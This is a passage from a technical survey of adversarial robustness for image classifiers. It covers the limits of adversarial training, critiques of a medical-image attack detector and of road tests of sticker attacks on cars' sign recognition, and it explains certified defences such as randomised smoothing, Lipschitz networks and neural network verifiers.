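For each image, adversarial training searches for the change that raises the loss most, usually with projected gradient descent, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. The search may miss the worst change. As Brau and colleagues point out, training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and does not guarantee robustness.

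The best accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has improved slowly. It rose from 47% in 2018 to 71%, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) then raised it to 74%. The leaderboard's best is now only slightly higher, and the 98 models that Bunzel catalogued for this budget average 53.44%.

To find out whether more computing would close the gap, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on synthetic images and fitted the formula

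L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Converted into accuracy, the formula levels off near 90%, about where they also put human performance on attacked images. Their best model took 300 million synthetic images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Matching people would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. That is an extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude, and a better training method would change it. It does suggest that nobody will get there by scaling up the methods of 2024.

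The protection is also narrow. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that robustness learned at one budget carries over poorly to others. Training with a large budget lowers accuracy on unaltered and slightly altered images, while training with a small budget fails against stronger attacks. Keeping a separate model for each budget multiplies the amount of training needed. Robustness carries over even less well to other types of attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attack types in which accuracy under the worst of the nine fell below random guessing. A model trained for L∞ changes should not be assumed to resist L2 changes until somebody has tested it.

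Robust models usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary models do. Bunzel matched 184 robust models to ordinary ones of the same or a similar design and found only two that were more accurate on these images, each by about 0.4 points. Publishing a robust model could also help attackers target another hospital's ordinary model. Across 36 models, *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that adversarial examples computed on adversarially trained networks transfer better to other networks than those computed on ordinary ones.

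### A detector for altered X-rays

A detector tries to flag altered inputs without changing the model. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) presents one for medical images. It adds random noise to an image, typically about 3% of the brightness range, and compares the model's output before and after. An unaltered image should keep roughly the same score, while an altered one should move back towards its original class because the noise disrupts the attacker's pattern. The detector repeats this eight times, takes the median and raises an alarm if the change exceeds a threshold. The standard threshold is twice the standard deviation of the changes seen in unaltered images.

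The paper tested its detection method with three networks on chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs, under four standard attacks. On average, the method caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. The best single result was 99.8%. The paper concludes that the method combines high effectiveness with "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", but its experiments included no adaptive attack.

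The tests favoured the detector in several ways. Each attack stopped as soon as the model changed its answer, which tends to leave an image only just on the wrong side of the boundary, where a little noise can push it back. The gradient attacks worked at strengths of 0.01 or less, a third of the typical noise. The developers chose the noise level for each network after comparing five, apparently on the same test images. They also dropped images that the model had misclassified before the attack and images on which the attack failed. Leaving out failed attacks is defensible, since they do no harm, but it makes the headline figure hard to compare with others. When they counted all 624 test X-rays for one network, the detector caught 86.1%.

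Even at 94.8%, the detector would be difficult for a hospital to use. If one image in 10,000 has been altered, it will raise about 300 false alarms for every correct one.

The larger problem is that similar detectors have failed. Tramèr and colleagues broke two from 2019 that also add noise and look for a change in the output. The first detector's developers had reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10. One adaptive attack cut that rate to 17%, and to 10% for a version of the detector that used ten kinds of noise. A second attack fooled the classifier every time and cut the detection rate to 0%, which was lower than the detector's false alarm rate on ordinary images. The other detector also checked how close an image lay to the boundary between classes. It caught none of the attacks against it, and they reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet.

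Both detectors failed for the same reason. Standard attacks tend to produce images that are unusually close to a decision boundary or that the model classifies with unusually high confidence, and the detectors relied on these traits. An attacker can avoid them, and Tramèr and colleagues did so by making adversarial examples that were about as stable as normal images and classified with about the same confidence.

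This doesn't prove that the radiology detector would fail, because it works on two-class medical models and the earlier detectors worked on photographs with many classes. Tramèr and colleagues also suspect that adversarial training of the classifier would make one of their attacks less effective, but the radiology networks had no such training.

To support the claim, the developers would need to let the attacker know the detector, its threshold and the kind of noise, though not the random numbers drawn for each image. The attack would have to continue after the model's answer changes and aim for images that stay wrong under noise. The developers should report how many images both fool the model and escape the detector, at a fixed false-alarm rate and over a range of budgets, including some larger than 0.01. A failed attack by an outside team would make a good result more credible, but it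 would show only that nobody had succeeded so far. A claim of "inability" needs a proof, which would hold only within a stated budget.

### Laboratory attacks on commercial cars

Most of these experiments give the attacker the weights and an exact digital copy of the input. Attacks on a product in use on the street might succeed much less often. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this on four car models from 2023 and 2024 that read traffic signs and display them to the driver, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025. They printed stickers designed to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign from the cars' software. Because that software is secret, they computed the stickers by applying each of three published methods to two publicly available research models.

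The attacks failed in all three runs for 28 of 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car. The other two combinations hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for attacks transferred between research models. The method with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial vehicle.

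The researchers think that memory is a major reason. They showed a sign to each car for as little as one second and then hid it. Three of the four cars still remembered it a minute later and forgot it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it. To plant a fake sign, it has to work only once. If an attack works with probability x at each of m independent moments, then

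- it hides a real sign with probability xᵐ
- it plants a fake one with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With x = 50% and m = 5, those are 3% and 97%. A laboratory that averages over video frames would report 50% for both. The researchers applied a version of this model to the three hiding methods, in tests where the attacker had the research model's weights. Average success rates fell from 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. A fake-sign attack from the same paper as the second method scored 87.6%. Those are calculations from measurements on research models, and the road tests covered only hiding.

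The results from the cars fit this explanation less well. The car without this memory also resisted every sticker, and the car that two stickers fooled had the memory. Some of the attacks must have failed for another reason, probably because a pattern computed on a research model often doesn't work on different commercial software.

The 6.67% figure may also be too low for real roads. The cars drove at 5 mph in a sunny rooftop car park. From 50 metres away, a car at that speed has about 22 seconds to detect the sign, but only about four at 30 mph. If an attack has a 90% chance of working in each second, the simple formula puts its overall chance at 10% in the car park and 66% on the road. Three runs are also very few, and no successes in three is compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. The claim that the results cover at least a third of such systems sold in the United States rests on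 the total sales of five brands, but the researchers drove only one model from each of four.

An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported fooling one commercial system consistently in real driving. The two findings are compatible because a particular product could still fail every time, even though published success rates overstated what an attacker could do to an unfamiliar one. The stickers were also not an adaptive attack, because nobody had designed them for these cars or their memory. Similarly, if a grid assistant keeps an overload warning on screen until someone clears it, hiding an overload from it would be harder than a test on single readings suggests, and faking one would be easier.

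### Judging a published defence

These questions are a reasonable minimum for an assessor who has only the paper and perhaps the code:

1. Is the claim specific enough to test? It should give an accuracy, a norm, a budget and what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues would let the attacker know at least the model's design and training method, and submit queries.
2. Did somebody design an attack for the final version of this defence? If the developers changed it after the test, they need to attack it again.
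3. Does the attack pursue the right goal, so that a higher score always means it is closer to success?
4. Did the attack run for long enough? For one defence, Tramèr and colleagues went up to 200 steps and ten new starting points and lowered accuracy by only one more point, which is reassuring. A defence that merely makes an attack ten times slower has not become more robust.
5. Is there a plot of success against budget that reaches 100%, and do black-box attacks do no better than white-box ones?
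6. Which images did the developers leave out of the success or detection rate?
7. Does the defence beat adversarial training alone, on the same network and at the same budget?
8. What does it cost in accuracy on unaltered images, false alarms and running time? One of the broken detectors needed thousands of runs of the model for a single image.
9. Can outsiders run the code and the trained model, and has anyone tried to break them?
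10. Did anyone test the whole product, including whatever it remembers between inputs?

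## Certifying predictions by adding random noise

A defence that survives every attack tried so far may still fail against a better one. Randomised smoothing can prove that no change to an input up to a given L2 norm will alter the prediction. The proof needs only the model's outputs, so it works for networks of any size or design, but the model has to answer by majority vote over many noisy copies of each input.

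Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, set out the standard procedure. For a chest X-ray it runs as follows:

1. Make 100 copies of the X-ray and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel. Run the ordinary classifier, called the base model, on each copy and note the most common class.
2. Do the same with 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that class.
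3. Calculate p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that the base model gives a noisy copy that class. The bound comes out too high with probability at most α, usually 0.1%.
4. If p is above 1/2, report the class and the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base model labels about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "normal". Then p is about 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, and R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. For comparison, a change with an L2 norm of 1 could alter 1,000 pixels by eight grey levels each.

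The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On an X-ray of 50,176 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 0.5 × 224 = 112, roughly a hundred times the certified radius. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, which takes the vote, so a hospital that certifies the smoothed model but uses the base model to classify its X-rays has no guarantee for those predictions.

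### Why a small change cannot overturn the vote

The noisy copies form a cloud of points centred on the X-ray. If an attacker changes the X-ray by δ, the cloud moves by δ but keeps its shape. The assessor knows only that the base model answers "normal" on at least 99% of the original cloud. The proof therefore calculates the smallest share of the moved cloud on which a base model with that property could answer "normal".

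Such a model can give other answers on at most 1% of the original cloud. Those answers do the most damage at points that are rare in the original cloud but common in the moved one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to tell two distributions apart, proves that no other placement is worse. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, these points are the ones furthest along the direction of δ, so the worst base model answers "normal" on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and something else on the other.

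That reduces a problem with 50,176 dimensions to one. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p), or 1.16, from the original X-ray. After a shift of length ‖δ‖, the share of the cloud on the "normal" side is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z. A shift of 0.5 leaves at least 91% of the votes for "normal", and a shift of 1.0 leaves at least 63%. At 1.16 the guaranteed share reaches 50%, and the certificate ends.

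Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because for any change longer than the radius, some base model with the same vote share would have its majority flip. A real network may well be stable beyond that radius, but proving it would take more information about the network.

### The limit set by sampling

Even if all n copies get the same class, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n), which is always less than 1. With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81. If σ = 0.5, R therefore cannot exceed about 1.9, even for a model that gives the same answer to every possible image.

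More samples raise this ceiling very slowly:

| Noisy copies | Largest possible R, with σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

*LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a deterministic certificate instead, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. At that rate, a hospital that certified 10,000 X-rays a year could expect up to ten false certificates. But cutting α, the allowed chance of a false certificate, from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same ceiling.

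A live system that needs a predicted class but no certified radius can use far fewer noisy copies. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues got a prediction from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds. The model abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close to pick a class at the required confidence. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can make the system abstain much more often. A change slightly smaller than the certified radius cannot reverse the majority, but it may bring the vote close enough to even that the system abstains. In a control room, that could leave the operator without an answer from the assistant just as a line overloads. The operator needs a procedure for abstentions, and the assessor should measure how often an attack can cause them.

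### More noise gives larger radii and lower accuracy

Since R is proportional to σ, it is tempting to add more noise. But noise also hides what the base model needs to see, so p falls and the majority is more often wrong. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies per image. Certified accuracy at each radius was as follows:

| Noise σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
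|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 28.58% | 11.22% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 19.34% | 10.30% | 4.89% |

The zeros come from the sampling ceiling, which is 0.80 for σ = 0.25 and 1.60 for σ = 0.5. Below its ceiling, the smaller σ usually gives higher certified accuracy. An assessor who needs a guarantee at radius 0.5 should choose σ = 0.25, because σ = 1.0 would lower certified accuracy by almost 25 points.

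Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images tolerate more noise, which should help with X-rays. But the loss of accuracy may be uneven across diagnoses. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) describes earlier work in which models assigned fewer inputs to some classes and more to others as σ grew. If a model recognises a condition only in a small region of possible images, it could almost stop reporting that condition while its overall accuracy stays high. A hospital should therefore ask for certified accuracy for each diagnosis.

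The base model also has to be accurate on noisy inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares older smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 in the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. At a radius of 0.5, one of these methods had a certified accuracy of 55.7% when the training images contained noise and 10.6%, about the same as guessing, with ordinary training.

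### Results since 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained their base model on noisy images and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked on full-resolution ImageNet images.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, cleaned the noisy copies with a diffusion model before passing them to an unmodified classifier. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. It normally works in hundreds of small steps, but here a single step was both faster and more accurate. The researchers attribute this to the new noise that each further step adds, which can only destroy information about the original image. The proof assumes nothing about the base model, so it still holds when the base model is a denoiser followed by a classifier. A bad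 denoiser would make the radii smaller, but they would still be valid.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, merged the two networks into one. They trained it first to represent an image in nearly the same way at neighbouring noise levels, and then to classify the image. Each noisy copy therefore needs only one pass.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet by L2 radius. The last row shows results for the method of Sun and colleagues, which sets σ separately for each image.

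| Method | Year | No change | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 2019 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2022 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, largest model | 2025 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 2026 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The first three rows show the best result at each radius from models with different σ, so no single model achieves a whole row. The last row describes one system. The test sets were also small. With the 500 images Lei and colleagues used, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by more than four percentage points either way.

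Lei and colleagues report that their model beats the diffusion method at every radius, but they compared it with their own rerun of that method, which used a weaker classifier and certified 61.0% at radius 0.5. The original diffusion result of 71.1% is still the best in the table at that radius. The newer model has the advantage at larger radii, where denoising works less well. At radius 3, the diffusion method certified only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method.

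The larger gain is in speed. On the same processor and with 10,000 copies per image, a smaller version of the new model took 6 seconds for each image, while the rerun diffusion method took 3 minutes 52 seconds. Another diffusion method, which denoises in several steps and takes a further vote on each copy, took 52 minutes.

### Choosing the noise separately for each input

Using the same σ for every input is a compromise, because an image far from any decision boundary can take more noise than one close to it. Several earlier methods picked a σ for each input and applied the usual formula, but Súkeník and colleagues show that this is invalid.

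The usual proof compares two Gaussian noise distributions with the same standard deviation σ, one centered on the original input and the other on the attacked input. If σ depends on the input, an attacker who moves the input may also change σ. The worst-case base model then misclassifies everything inside a ball, or everything outside one, instead of everything on one side of a flat boundary.

This matters a great deal in high dimensions. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 almost always has a norm within about 1 of 222, and the noisy copies lie in a thin shell. If σ falls by 1%, the shell's radius shrinks by about 2.2 and the new shell hardly overlaps the old one. A base model could then output "normal" throughout one shell and "abnormal" throughout the other, so votes from one are almost no evidence about votes from the other. For images of this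 size and p = 0.99, Súkeník and colleagues calculate that no certificate is possible if σ at the changed input is less than 99.5% of its original value.

Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that σ stays the same near the input. Their system allows only a few values of σ, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. One smoothed model, which uses fixed noise, selects the value, and its certificate gives a radius R₁ within which that choice cannot change. Another smoothed model classifies the image with the chosen σ and gives a radius R₂ in the usual way. Within the smaller of the two radii σ is constant, so the standard proof applies. If R₁ is 0.9 and R₂ is 1.16, the certified radius is 0.9. Either certificate could be false, so each gets half of the permitted error probability.

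On CIFAR-10, the paper reports relative gains of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% over another method that varies σ, at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. The first gain is a rise from 39.15% to 45.27%, but a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies 49.46%. Fixed noise also does better on ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 at every reported radius up to 1.5 and σ = 1.0 at 2.0. An assessor whose threat model already specifies a perturbation budget would therefore do better with a fixed σ. The new method suits someone who wants some protection across a wide range of radii from one system, but it takes 22.6 seconds per input instead of 14.1.

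### Replacing the samples with a single prediction

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, an assessor could certify 1,000 test images in about 31 hours, which is acceptable for a test done once. A clinic that takes four X-rays a day could even certify each one as it arrives, but a robot or car could not wait 110 seconds for each prediction. A grid assistant on a five-minute cycle might have enough time, especially since a network that processes a hundred measurements is likely to run much faster than one that processes photographs.

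Some methods reduce the number of noisy copies by stopping early when an input is easy. The Laplace-bridged method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear around the input, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) does no sampling once the system is running. Instead, it makes 10,000 noisy copies of every training image in advance, records how the base model votes on them, and trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote from the clean image.

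A predicted vote is not a bound, so they calibrate it. On a set of held-out images, they compare the surrogate's predicted share for its top class, q, with a lower confidence bound from real sampling. From the differences they calculate an offset, δ, large enough to cover a chosen proportion of the images. (This δ is a probability, not a change to the input.) For a new image, the system calculates

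R = σΦ⁻¹(q − δ)

from one pass of the surrogate, and certifies nothing if q − δ is 1/2 or less.

On four image datasets, the share of images that this method classified correctly and certified at any radius was within 0.84 points of the share from full sampling. But the main comparison allowed a failure probability of 25% for both methods, compared with the usual 0.1%. Stricter levels need a much larger offset. With σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, an image with q = 0.97 would fare as follows:

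| Permitted failure probability | Offset δ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.04 |

At the 1% level, even q = 1 would give a radius of only about 0.06, while ordinary sampling with 10,000 copies can give a radius of 0.80 at a failure probability of 0.1%. On CIFAR-100, the offset δ at the 1% level is 0.76, so q − δ is at most 0.24. The paper's definition counts an image as certified only if q − δ exceeds 1/2, so the method can certify nothing at this level. Yet the paper lists the same certified accuracy, 33.91%, at every level, which contradicts that definition and makes its accuracy figures for the stricter levels unreliable.

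Preparing the training data takes as much computation as certifying every training image by sampling, so the method reduces total computation only after about as many inputs as there were training images. With 50,000 training images, that takes about six months for a grid assistant that runs 288 times a day and 34 years for the clinic.

Park and colleagues prove that, for a new input drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images, the probability that q − δ exceeds the true vote share is at most the permitted level. When q − δ is above 1/2 and does not exceed the true vote share, the smoothed model would give the same class as the surrogate and would keep giving it for every change up to R.

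This is weaker than an ordinary smoothing certificate. Sampling limits the chance of error separately for every input. The surrogate's error rate is an average over inputs, so its errors could all fall on one group of patients or be concentrated among the certified images. If the method certifies half of all images at the 25% level, the theorem allows up to half of those certificates to be false. The average holds only while new inputs resemble the calibration set, and Park and colleagues accept that a shift may make recalibration necessary.

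The most serious gap is that the surrogate can be attacked. The certificate for an original X-ray applies to the smoothed model's predictions on altered versions of it, but the running system gives the altered X-ray to the surrogate. The surrogate is an ordinary network, and an attacker can search for a change within R that makes it output the wrong class with a high q. The calibration does not cover X-rays chosen by an attacker, so the system could attach a false certificate to a wrong prediction. The paper's experiments include no such attack. A hospital that wants protection from deliberate changes still has to run the noisy vote on each X-ray it receives, though 100 copies may be enough if it needs only the class.

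## Certifying predictions by bounding the network's output

Randomised smoothing uses only the network's answers. An assessor who also has the weights can calculate how far the scores could move when the input changes within the attack budget. If the leading class stays ahead over that range, no attack within the budget can change the prediction. Developers can make this calculation easy by building a network whose sensitivity they know in advance. For an already trained network, the assessor runs a verifier.

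### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A network has Lipschitz constant L if changing its input never changes its list of scores by more than L times as much, with both changes measured in the L2 norm. Brau and colleagues explain how to use this bound to certify a prediction with a single run of the network.

Suppose a change δ lowers the top score by a and raises the next score by b, which closes the gap between them by a + b. The Lipschitz constant limits a and b jointly, because √(a² + b²) ≤ L‖δ‖. For a fixed value of √(a² + b²), the sum a + b is largest when a = b, and it is then √2 times that value. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2 · L‖δ‖, and the prediction cannot change while ‖δ‖ is smaller than

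R = (top score − next score) / (L√2).

A network with L = 1 might give an X-ray scores of 3.1 for "normal" and 1.7 for "abnormal". The gap is 1.4, so R = 1.4/1.414, or about 0.99. With the same scores and L = 100, R would be only 0.0099.

An easy way to find an upper bound on L is to multiply the constants of the layers. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a change in its input. For a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it is 1. But the product is often far larger than L. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each can double a change, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. If each of ten layers doubles the overestimate, the certified radius is about 1,000 times too small.

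*LipNeXt* avoids this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing the distances between them. The product of their Lipschitz constants is exactly 1, however many matrices the network has. An ordinary training step destroys orthogonality, and earlier networks restored it with formulas that took a lot of computation. LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, which it approximates with the first few terms of a series. It removes the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. It shifts some features by one position to combine information from neighbouring pixels. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

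These savings made it practical to train networks with one and two billion weights. The table compares their ImageNet results with those of two earlier Lipschitz networks, LiResNet and BRONet. Each pair of figures gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy.

| Network | Weights | Trained for radius 36/255 | Trained for radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
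| BRONet, with extra generated images | 86 million | 52.3%, 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, LipNeXt has over 20 times as many weights as BRONet but certifies only half a point more. It is, however, clearly more accurate on unaltered images and used no generated images. This radius is small. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, it allows one value to change by 36 levels, or all 150,528 values to change by less than a tenth of a level each. At radius 1, LipNeXt beats LiResNet by eight points but is still far behind the best smoothing result of 54.3%.

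Adding weights to a network can lower its certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 million to 256 million weights raised accuracy on unaltered images from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. The paper attributes the drop to the small training set. With generated images added to that set, a network of 512 million weights reached 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. A hospital that trains on a few thousand X-rays could easily lose certified accuracy in the same way by using a larger network.

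The hospital would also have to train such a network from scratch, because it cannot convert one it has already bought. Vision transformers are especially hard to certify this way because their attention layers have no simple Lipschitz bound.

### Bounding the output of a trained network

To certify one prediction of a trained network, a verifier subtracts another class's score from the score of the correct class and tries to prove that the difference stays above zero for every permitted input. It repeats this for each of the other classes. The steps are easiest to follow on a very small network with two inputs and the output

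y = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) + 0.1, where a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂ − 0.6.

The inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2 give y = 0.3. An attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, and the assessor wants to know whether y stays positive.

**Interval bounds** carry a lowest and a highest value through each step. Here x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, so a lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and b between −0.1 and 0.3. ReLU(a) is then at least 0.1 and ReLU(b) at most 0.3, which gives y ≥ 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.1. This bound cannot settle whether y can be negative, because ReLU(a) is smallest when x₁ = 0.4 and ReLU(b) is largest when x₁ = 0.6, and x₁ cannot be both. In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer.

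**Linear relaxation** keeps track of x₁ and x₂ by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. Since a is never negative here, ReLU(a) is simply a. For b between −0.1 and 0.3, ReLU(b) never rises above the line 0.75b + 0.075, which joins its two end points. Substituting these gives

y ≥ a − (0.75b + 0.075) + 0.1 = 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ + 0.475.

The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.05, so y is always positive. CROWN computes this kind of bound for a whole network, working back from the output to the inputs.

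For any slope α between 0 and 1, αb never exceeds ReLU(b), so any of these slopes gives a valid lower line for the ReLU. The upper bound on y depends on this line. The bound is 0.6 with α = 0 and 0.5, the true maximum, with α = 1. A large network can have thousands of such slopes, and α-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent to make the bound as tight as it can.

**Branch and bound** is for cases that the lines leave open. Suppose the assessor needs y to be at least 0.08, so the linear bound of 0.05 is not enough. The verifier splits the problem by the sign of b:

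- If b ≥ 0, then ReLU(b) = b and y = 0.7 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.1.
- If b ≤ 0, then ReLU(b) = 0 and y = x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, which is at least 0.2.

Together these prove that y is at least 0.1 for every permitted input. No higher bound is possible, because the inputs 0.4 and 0.3 give exactly 0.1.

The bound of 0.2 is looser than it needs to be because it comes from x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where b = 0.1, while this case covers only inputs with b ≤ 0. β-CROWN uses that condition by adding β · b to the output y, with β ≥ 0. Since b ≤ 0, the sum is at most y, so any lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on y. With β = 1, the sum is 2x₁ − 0.5, which is at least 0.3.

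A network with 30 undecided ReLUs could require checking 2³⁰ cases, more than a billion, but good bounds settle most of them early. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that combines these methods and can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

### Why a verifier may answer "unknown"

All these bounds are sound in exact arithmetic, though rounding errors can invalidate them on a real computer. A verifier is also complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample, meaning a permitted input that violates it. Interval bounds alone are incomplete. In the small network, they could not prove that y stays positive even though no counterexample exists, so a verifier using only these bounds would have to answer "unknown". Branch and bound over the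 ReLUs is complete, but it also answers "unknown" if it runs out of time. An assessor should count such an input as uncertified, not as broken.

No known algorithm avoids this for every network. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues note, because such a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "p or q or not r". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes several test sets, including one made up of puzzles encoded in this way.

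Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). ReLU(r − p − q) is 1 when the clause above is false and 0 when it is true, so the sum of such terms over all the clauses counts the false ones. To rule out values between 0 and 1, a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs, since each of these terms is zero only at 0 and 1. An input that makes both sums zero solves the puzzle. If the property is that no such input exists, finding a counterexample means solving the puzzle.

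A fast complete verifier would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle and every other problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is itself in NP because a proposed one is easy to check. This result concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are much easier.

### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, tests how many properties they can prove or disprove within a time limit. In 2025, seven verifiers competed on 16 regular benchmarks, with nine more in an extended track. Each benchmark is a set of instances, each with a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores nothing. Guessing therefore raises a verifier's expected score only if more than 15 in 16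 guesses are right, which would be a very lax standard for a safety certificate. The best verifier on each benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get proportional scores, so the maximum for the regular track is 1,600.

Kaulen and colleagues give two rankings because some counterexamples that worked on one computer failed on another, where rounding moved the output slightly to the other side of the limit. In the strict ranking, a counterexample counts only if it violates the property on the organisers' machine with no allowance for error. The tolerant ranking allows an error of one millionth.

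| Verifier | Score, strict | Score, tolerant | Instances solved, tolerant | Wrong or unsupported answers, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 95% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 90% | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 77% | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 69% | 20 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 59% | 0 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 40% | 19 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 39% | 437 |

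The strict ranking gave credit for proofs that were almost certainly false. On one benchmark, every instance has a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof is wrong, yet NeuralSAT got points for 12 proofs and CORA for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had designed the benchmark. On CIFAR-100, NNV claimed to have proved 190 of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the two tools must contradict each other on at least 19. NNV came first on that benchmark in the strict ranking and scored zero in the tolerant one. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the false proofs. SobolBox infers many of its proofs from samples, and its developer describes them as unsound.

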